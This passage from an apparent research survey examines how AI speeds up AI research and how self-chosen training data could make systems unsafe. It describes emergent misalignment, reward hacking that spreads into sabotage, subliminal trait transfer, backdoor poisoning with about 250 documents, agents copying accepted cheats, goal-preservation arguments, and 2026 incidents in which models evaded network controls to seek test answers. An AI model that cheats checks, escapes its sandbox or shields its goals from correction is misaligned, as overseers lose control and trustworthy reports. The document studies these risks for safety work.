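Most of the systems in the census improve an agent or a model on particular tasks. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to do one part of AI research, proposing changes to how developers build and train language models. Their system, LM2LM, starts from Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights. It reads a description of a small model and the results of earlier experiments, then proposes a change to the small model's architecture, training objective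 or optimisation. A second model writes the code, and a training run measures how much the change lowers the loss.

Training such a system by testing its proposals and rewarding the ones that work would take too much compute. One run of a model with 486 million weights takes about 45 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning might need 25,600 proposals, which would take 1.15 million GPU hours and cost more than $16 million.

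LM2LM replaces most of these runs with predictions. A language model with fixed weights reads records of real experiments, initially 100, and predicts the gain from each new proposal. This prediction serves as the reward. As with Zhou's self-judging model, the system could learn to make proposals that the predictor overrates, so Lin and colleagues periodically run the proposals with the highest predictions and add the measured results to the records. Without these updates, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random.

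The researchers then tested the trained system in real training runs, on models and settings they had held back. The table covers ordinary language models, which predict the next token.

| Source of the proposals | Average fall in loss (thousandths of a bit per byte) | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 experimental records | 6.2 | 30% |
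| LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% |

LM2LM's average gain is almost three times that of GPT-6 Sol with the records. But LM2LM won only 52% of direct comparisons, so its advantage comes from a few large successes. That is still valuable in research, where a laboratory can discard the failures and keep the best result.

The comparison between Qwen before and after training resembles a swap test. Both versions made proposals from the same research states, and the trained version won 93% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that training can produce a better improver. But people designed the training procedure, and the models being improved were small ones rather than Qwen itself. Nobody used the trained Qwen to train the next improver, so the experiment shows one round of improvement but not yet a recursive process.

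LM2LM acquires knowledge about research by running the experiments that look most promising and learning from the outcomes. Its proposals don't change the text that the small models train on. The rule for choosing experiments stayed fixed, so the system improved at proposing changes but not at deciding which evidence to collect.

### What Anthropic reported from inside

Laboratories work on a far larger scale than these studies, but without comparable controls. According to internal figures that Anthropic published in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. The 80% is a conservative count because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and the code not attributed to Claude includes automatically generated files.

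But the share of code Claude writes is a weak measure of the pace of research. If an engineer decides what to build, describes it to Claude and reviews the result, Claude can write every line without contributing an idea. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human review has also become a bottleneck.

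A second measure is a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. The results show superhuman performance on a task where someone else sets the goal and a program can check the result, which are also the conditions where self-training works best.

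Claude had more freedom in the project on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, where Claude agents far outscored two human researchers. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. Besides the trouble transferring the result to full-sized models, the comparison was uneven because the agents spent 800 hours, while two people working 40 hours each would have spent 80.

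Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher took an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

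These were moments when people had chosen poorly. On 127 others, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. At win rates of 64% on poor choices and 20% on strong ones, a model would beat the person in at least half of all decisions only if more than two-thirds of the person's choices were poor. Claude's judgement improved noticeably in five months, but this test doesn't show that it matches a good researcher's.

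### From more code to more research

In an analysis published by METR, Thomas Kwa tries to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. The simplest version of the calculation treats research as a product of coding and everything else, such as thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. If *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, then their productivity rises by

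$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is 2.8, assuming that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times faster, *U* would be 3.2.

Surprisingly, the answer barely depends on how well coding can replace a researcher's other work, as measured by the elasticity of substitution between them.

| Elasticity | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Productivity gain |
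|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers move time away from coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if each hour of coding had become enormously more productive, which would free many hours for the other work. When code is a good substitute for the other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain in productivity per hour explains the same output. The two effects almost cancel at *M* = 8.

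The calculation is much more sensitive to what counts as code. In an earlier METR trial, developers with access to AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks, a range that reflects the small sample. Dividing by Kwa's central guess of 1.83 reduces the increase from a factor of 8 to 4.4. If half of the remaining code also had no research value, the increase would be a factor of 2.2 and the productivity gain only about 1.5. This is a realistic worry because people now write project dashboards and other minor tools that they would never have written by hand.

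Kwa allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code and estimates about 2.5, but notes that some colleagues at METR disagree. The estimate is plausible, but it rests on one number that Anthropic itself considers inflated. Staff impressions can't settle the question either. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI, but developers in the METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. That trial used much older models, so it is better evidence that self-reports are unreliable than of how useful AI is now.

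### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

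The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

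When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning on written reasoning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain this. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up this way in 2024 but did in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit later. This explanation is serious because it doesn't require AI to be speeding up AI research, and it fits the smaller acceleration across all developers. It doesn't explain why METR, which saw Anthropic's internal records, still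 credits AI with most of the current acceleration.

The shape of the change is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based only on the released models, one could argue that capability jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise rose at its old rate. The unreleased models make that hard to maintain. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. The index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the acceleration. At 1.63 times the earlier rate, it would rise by about 25 points a year, and a single jump of four points would account for the rest of one year's gain. The forecast for the next year would then be about 25 points rather than 29.

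### Is it a loop or a better tool?

A single improvement in tools could double the pace without a self-improvement loop. Whether the speedup lasts may help distinguish the two cases. Under the growth equation, a speedup from a one-off gain in research effort should fade, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, and a steadily growing workforce triples software efficiency every year, a new tool that suddenly doubles research effort immediately doubles the speed of software progress. After a year, though, progress is only about 1.26 times as fast as it was before the tool. To sustain the doubled pace, effort has to keep growing faster than it did before. So a doubled pace that lasted several years, with no extra compute or hiring to explain it, would be good evidence of a loop. One year of scores from a few models can't distinguish a sustained pace from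 one that is slowly fading.

Cotra (2026) uses this reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The calculation accounts for growth in training compute, which also makes models more capable. If compute growth used to supply a third to a half of all progress and hasn't sped up, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for total progress to double.

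Software progress depends on experiments as well as researchers' labour, so speeding it up by some factor takes a larger gain in labour. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for software to allow for uncertainty, which gives 4 to 9 for labour, then raises this to about 10 because ideas have become harder to find since the acceleration began. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. Cotra also thinks the company has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

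A tenfold gain is much larger than Kwa's 2.5, though the estimates cover different periods and Kwa counts only the effect of coding agents up to the second quarter of 2026. With Greenblatt's exponents, a 2.5-fold gain in labour makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast and total progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, which is at the low end of what METR considers plausible. Either AI's help grew a great deal between spring and autumn, or something besides researchers' productivity contributed to the acceleration.

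METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR could say what kinds of evidence it had to leave out, and says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

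### How much of the credit belongs to compute?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that compute for experiments may explain much of it. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company would want to give them more chips.

Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and Anthropic raises experiment compute by the same factor. Under Greenblatt's formula, software progress speeds up by

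$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute, and the other 20% is still due to something else.

The result depends on Anthropic having raised experiment compute in step with productivity, which would make sense if each additional chip cost the same as the last. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that for AI to supply 80% of the joint gain, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal increase. A steep rise in cost is plausible, since chips were scarce in 2026 and the company also needed them for customers.

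Dividing the credit is also difficult because AI may be the reason the company bought more compute. Suppose *K* is 3. With no additional compute, AI would have made software progress 1.8 times as fast, and with three times the compute it makes it 3 times as fast. But if the company bought the additional chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test, neither gain would have happened without AI. Counting this way, AI caused the whole effect, and METR's 80% is compatible with Tadepalli's 44%.

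It seems right to include the purchases AI prompted when judging whether it has changed the pace of research, but only the 1.8 matters for predicting whether a loop could run on a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli's argument is therefore a strong objection to predicting a software-only explosion from the current acceleration, but a weaker objection to the claim that AI is accelerating research today.

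Better data could narrow this disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs and how they allocate their compute. Comparing experiment compute over the past two years with the capability scores would show whether the two rose together.

### Where AI researchers still fail

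Deciding what to try is still the weak point of AI research agents. Lin and colleagues note that they can carry out complex experiments but struggle to find changes that bring meaningful improvements. In their tests, when GPT-6 Sol had no experimental records to read, about half of its proposals made the small model worse. Anthropic also still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement when Claude has to choose goals, in both engineering and research.

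This weakness is compatible with METR's finding. Anthropic's staff say that people come up with the ideas and models carry out and test them about ten times faster. If carrying out and testing ideas used to take 60% of a project's time, making that work ten times faster cuts the project to 46% of its former length, a speed-up of about 2.2, without the model inventing anything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise finds that coding agents speed up the company's research but perform unevenly.

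Poor judgement is evidence against the stronger conclusion that the acceleration will continue without people. If only execution gets faster, the remaining 40% of the project limits the overall speedup. Naam's objection that the loop is too weak to sustain itself remains reasonable on this evidence, although Claude's judgement is improving. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from many small steps of scaling up, finding faults and fixing them, and seldom from a brilliant idea. That may well be true of the past decade, but it doesn't show whether AI could keep finding worthwhile small steps once the ones people had already thought of ran out.

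### How much of this is about data?

The public record doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI systems choosing or making their own training data. Anthropic's 80% figure covers lines of code whether they belong to a web crawler, a document filter, a set of practice problems or a billing page. The capability index measures only the finished model, so it doesn't separate gains due to better text from gains due to better algorithms.

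The individual tests are only slightly relevant to self-directed acquisition of data and knowledge. Anthropic's speed test concerns how fast training code runs, and LM2LM's proposals leave the training text unchanged. Anthropic's judgement test drew on open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. The supervision project is the most relevant, because its agents looked for ways to help a strong model learn more from a weak supervisor's flawed examples. However, people had already chosen that problem for the agents.

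Data work probably contributes a lot, since finding documents, comparing selections of text, creating practice tasks and building verifiers mostly require code, which AI now writes quickly. METR reportedly had access to separate measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, so some of the relevant evidence may be in the material that Anthropic redacted.

However, the published experiments in which agents chose data on their own gave modest results. AutoData's programs barely beat random selection at the largest size tested, and in ParetoRSI-Gym the agents usually did best before the final round. The laboratories have stronger models and much more compute than those researchers, so their agents may do better, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

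A laboratory could find out with a version of the swap test. It would compare the procedure it used a year ago to choose and generate training data with the version that AI agents have since revised. It would give both procedures the same source material and compute budget, then train a new model of the same design on each resulting dataset. If the model trained on the revised procedure's data scored higher on a held-out test, the laboratory would know that its data work had improved. It could then repeat the comparison with a version that only people had revised, to see how much of the improvement came from AI.

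## How could self-chosen data make a system unsafe?

A held-out chemistry test shows whether new data made a model better at chemistry, but not whether the same data made it more likely to deceive people or to help with a crime. A system that selects data by test scores alone will miss such a change, and in a recursive process the changed model then chooses or writes the next batch.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

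In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained safety-trained language models on insecure computer code. The models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Even a remark such as "I am bored" could prompt a harmful answer (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

One explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of writer, some of them careless or malicious, and training it to write insecure code can make it slightly more like those writers in everything it does. Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that models learn this general shift more easily than misbehaviour confined to one subject. Another explanation is that new training makes the model forget some of its safety training, much as SEAL's later updates weakened its memory of earlier passages,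 and habits from pretraining return.

If models became misaligned only by imitating bad writers, high-quality answers would be harmless, whereas forgetting could follow from training on almost anything. Zhang and colleagues trained on chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, using the highest-voted answers in one training set and the lowest-voted answers in another. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the lowest-voted answers caused more. Since good answers didn't prevent the problem, forgetting probably plays some part. A system could therefore become misaligned even if it chose to learn chemistry from reputable sources.

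In most cases, the more closely a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it became. Zhang and colleagues changed the schedule of training steps and found no run that fitted the data equally well and behaved clearly better. But they only used models of at most 32 billion weights, and trained them with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Average harmlessness scores also varied by question, from 73, which counts as misaligned, to 99, so a short safety test could easily miss the damage.

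Betley and colleagues deliberately picked insecure code, which a self-improving system might never do. Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed how something similar could arise from ordinary training. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks whose checks it could cheat. Once the model had learned to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users, though it was rewarded for neither. The researchers had told the model about possible cheats in advance, so the experiment is better evidence of what follows from cheating than of how often cheating starts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites three other studies in which reward hacking spread to unrelated tasks.

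A system that trains on whatever passes its tests also trains on attempts that passed by cheating, and these make up a larger share of its data as its tasks get harder. Suppose 1% of its attempts pass by cheating, whatever the difficulty. If another 60% pass honestly on easy tasks, cheating accounts for 1.6% of the training data from those tasks. The share rises to 17% on hard tasks if only 5% pass honestly.

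### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Reading the data before training would catch insecure code, but it might miss harmful data that looks harmless. Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, an effect Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning.

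They found no such transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. Let *J* be a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product shows how far this movement points towards the teacher's change:

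$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the prompts are only requests for numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different, so the product is no longer a square and could have either sign.

If harmful traits can pass through training data only between models that share a base model, that would reassure a laboratory that buys data from another company's model, but it wouldn't protect a system that trains on its own output, because the model producing the data and the model learning from it have the same base.

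Later papers disagree about almost everything else. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports the requirement that teacher and student share a base model. It compares the teacher to a random network that scrambles a preference into slight shifts in the numbers, and only a student with the same internal structure can unscramble them. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in starting weights, pretraining text, size or architecture. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect disappears when training adjusts all the weights instead of using LoRA, and that it depends on details such as the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, found that LoRA isn't necessary.

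Differences in set-up may explain part of the conflict. In one of the two settings in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which carry far more information than a list of numbers. The effect seems real, but nobody can yet predict when it will appear.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Aden-Ali and colleagues as showing that hidden traits can also pass through data selection. A model might therefore pass on a trait just by choosing among documents that other people wrote, even if none of them contained anything suspicious. *Cross-Trait Transfer* also describes subliminal learning as apparently brittle, so this is a reason for caution rather than a demonstrated danger in real systems.

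### Material planted by outsiders

Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to influence a model that learns from the web. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents that teach a model a hidden behaviour. A common aim is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a trigger phrase and act normally otherwise.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights and up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

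The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Reaching 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team found the same pattern in a more worrying test, where the trigger made a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

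The main open question is whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Producing gibberish is also easy for a model to learn, and subtler behaviour could take more examples. The figure of 250 poisoned documents is therefore striking for one simple attack, but it isn't a general estimate of how many it would take to corrupt a frontier model.

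When a system chooses its own data, careful selection protects it against random junk much better than against pages written to pass its filter. Suppose the system keeps the best 2% of the pages it finds, and an attacker wants to get 250 planted pages through. If planted pages passed at that same rate, the attacker would need 12,500 of them. An attacker who knew what the filter rewards might get 80% through and would need only 313.

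Agents that collect software face a similar problem. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, made 371 test cases, and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The most cautious of six models refused 7% of the time, and two refused fewer than one in 300. All six are well behind current models. Explicit instructions to check for safety also raised refusals to about 69% in the two models with reported results. Still, an agent that judges code by its usefulness has little reason to check what else the code does.

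### Losing safe behaviour while gaining skill

Shao and colleagues mainly studied agents that become less safe with no attacker involved, which they call "misevolution". They tested models before and after several kinds of self-improvement, including models that Absolute Zero had trained on coding tasks the models invented themselves. Safety scores fell in every self-trained model, although the self-made tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training and tested safety every ten steps, the decline was gradual. Extra safety training afterwards recovered only part of the loss.

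Agents can also become less safe without further training. One coding agent kept notes on strategies that had worked, and another system searched for a better sequence of steps for its agents to follow. Both became much less likely to refuse harmful coding requests.

| What changed | Harmful requests refused, before | After | Harmful requests carried out, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
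| Sequence of steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new sequence of steps looked harmless. The system made three attempts at each task and combined them into a final answer, favouring the most detailed attempt. Favouring detail helps with ordinary programming, but when the request is for malware, it means favouring the most dangerous attempt.

In another case, a customer-service agent stored its past actions and the ratings it received over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Its safety collapsed suddenly, by round 60. The agent had learned the wrong lesson from accurate records, so checking them for errors wouldn't have helped.

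The evidence has some weak points. Most of the Absolute Zero models started from base models, which have had little or no safety training to lose. The refund collapse comes from a simulation scored on ten test questions. The self-training comparison has no control group trained for equally long on ordinary human data. Earlier research found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, as the highest-voted chemistry answers did, so some of the loss may come from training of any kind. Chen and colleagues mention a newer benchmark that makes the needed comparison, running agents with and without updates to trace safety failures to particular changes.

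Zhao and colleagues, who built Absolute Zero, reported a warning sign that they call the "uh-oh moment". While inventing a programming task meant to be hard to solve, the version based on Llama 3.1 wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One passage from a small model is weak evidence about its goals, and a model that has read a lot of science fiction might write such a sentence without any self-training. The measured decline in safety scores is much better evidence.

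### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced this rise to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

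Once the shared record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. Accepting a cheat signals that it is allowed, but the code also shows agents how to cheat, and they can still see it after a rejection.

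Whether the habit of cheating lasts matters more for a system that learns from its records. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread readily between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

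The cheating spread fast and then mostly faded, at least while the weights stayed fixed. Vaid calls it an open problem whether an accepted cheat would do lasting harm if it entered a shared memory or a training set. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results suggest that training on such a cheat could.

Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, one type of task and a cheat that Vaid had planted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In another 2026 study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

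### Would a system choose data to serve its own goals?

None of these routes requires a system to have a goal, but Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources, improve itself and keep that goal unchanged. Money, computing power and access help with most goals, so a system could seek them without valuing them for their own sake. A system that uses its current goal to judge proposed changes will usually reject a change to that goal, because its successor would then work towards something else.

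The argument applies to how a system compares possible training sets. Suppose an agent's only goal is to solve chemistry problems, and it can choose between two sets. The first would let its successor solve 90% of the problems it attempts, but would also shift its interests so that it attempts only a third of all problems. The second would let its successor solve 60%, and the successor would still attempt them all. The second set is better by the agent's present goal, because its successor would solve 60% of all problems instead of 30%.

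An agent that reasoned this way might avoid documents likely to change its goal, or write examples that reinforce it. The influence score described earlier would help it do this if the target questions were about the agent's values. The agent might also favour material that gives it access, such as descriptions of the network it runs on or of the tests it has to pass. People would find such choices hard to spot, because an agent might choose a manual on network security simply to learn the subject.

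Omohundro's argument is strongest for a system that plans over long periods and ranks futures by a stable goal. A model that has learned to finish the task in front of it may have no preference about its successor. If a system's goal is limited, such as fixing one program, extra resources have no value to it once the program works. If the goal includes accepting correction, preserving that goal would be desirable. The argument gives a reason to look for these behaviours in capable agents, but it doesn't show that today's models have the kind of goals it assumes.

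Something like goal preservation could happen without any planning or preference on the model's part. A model that writes its own training examples tends to write ones that match its present behaviour, so training on them further entrenches that behaviour.

### Models that entered real systems

In 2026, several models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The largest case was at OpenAI in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then entered parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face held answers to the test the models were taking. The break-in was therefore partly an unauthorized search for data.

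OpenAI's investigation found that attempts to find hidden files or probe the limits of the system became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved in the incident. The training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have carried over to the test. Tasks that looked impossible also contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

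Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group, which resembles Omohundro's prediction. Other behaviour looked less like shrewd planning. Many agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, but after a fuller investigation it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.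 One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though in reruns it usually carried on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Fortune that OpenAI's models had pursued their goal in an unexpected way but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". This seems right for most of what happened. Neither company's account describes a model trying to choose its own training data or protect its values from change, so the incidents are evidence that the models pursued a task carelessly, not that they had a drive to self-improve.

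However, Omohundro's argument about resources implies that a capable agent will seek access because access helps with its task, even if it has no special drive to do so. Some of these agents did roughly that. So the incidents give some support to this argument, but almost none to the argument about preserving goals.

They also don't show how much the agents corrupted each other. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of the causes, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the shared messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the messages may mostly have helped agents that would have misbehaved anyway.

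### How small risks add up

A risk that looks acceptable in one round of self-improvement can become close to certain over many. If each round has a chance *p* of introducing a lasting harmful change, the chance of at least one such change in *k* rounds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 1%, this is about 10% after 10 rounds and 63% after 100.

There are two ways to correct this. A check before training can block some harmful changes, which lowers *p*. A repair step can find and undo a change that got through. If a repair succeeds with probability *d* in each round, the chance that the system is in a harmful state after *k* rounds is

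$$h_k = \frac{p}{p+d}\left(1-(1-p-d)^k\right)$$

The table uses invented rates, with *p* = 1% before any check.

| Correction | Harmful after 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Check blocks 90% of harmful changes | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Repair succeeds 10% of the time | 6.3% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Both | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Repair succeeds 0.1% of the time | 9.5% | 61% | 91% |

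The check alone makes the system last ten times as many rounds, but the risk keeps rising. With repair, the risk levels off, and even a fairly poor repair step works better than a good check over 1,000 rounds. The system would still turn harmful about nine times in that period and stay harmful for an average of ten rounds each time, so repair is good enough only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

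The formulas assume a sudden change, like the customer-service agent's discovery about refunds, but safety can also decline gradually, as in the Absolute Zero models. If each round lowers a safety test score by half a point, the score falls 50 points over 100 rounds. If a correction step after each round restores a tenth of the total loss, the remaining loss never exceeds 4.5 points.

Nobody knows the real value of *p*. Chen and colleagues report that REUSE, a procedure for deciding which changes to keep, cut the share of wrongly accepted changes from as much as 20.7% to zero in its developers' experiments. This is encouraging, but those errors were changes that only appeared to be improvements, and they weren't necessarily harmful. Being 95% confident that *p* is below 0.1% would require examining about 3,000 independent rounds and finding no harmful change in any of them.

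The rates may not stay constant either. A harmful change can raise *p* if the altered model writes the next batch of data, and lower *d* if it makes the problem harder to detect. The last row of the table shows how much a lower *d* could matter. In one example, Anthropic ran new monitors on its incident records, and those that read a model's reasoning missed the most serious case because they too accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation.

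## How can people oversee a system that chooses its own data?

People can inspect a system's sources, the data it selects, its rule for selecting data, and the resulting model, so that small risks don't add up over many rounds.

| What people inspect | What a check can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Material from unknown or untrustworthy publishers | Altered pages on trusted sites, and good material with bad side effects |
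| Selected data | Visible problems such as malware or wrong answers | Rare documents, and traits carried by harmless-looking text |
| Selection rule | A rule that favours the wrong kind of material | Preferences buried in a model that does the choosing |
| Resulting model | Any change in behaviour that the tests cover, whatever caused it | Behaviour that appears only in untested situations |

### More text than anyone can read

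A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads 120,000 words a day. At that rate, reading a billion words of self-selected text would take over 8,000 working days, or about 33 years. A billion words is very little for a language model. DeepSeek's training set of 32 trillion tokens, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token, would take 800,000 people a year to read.

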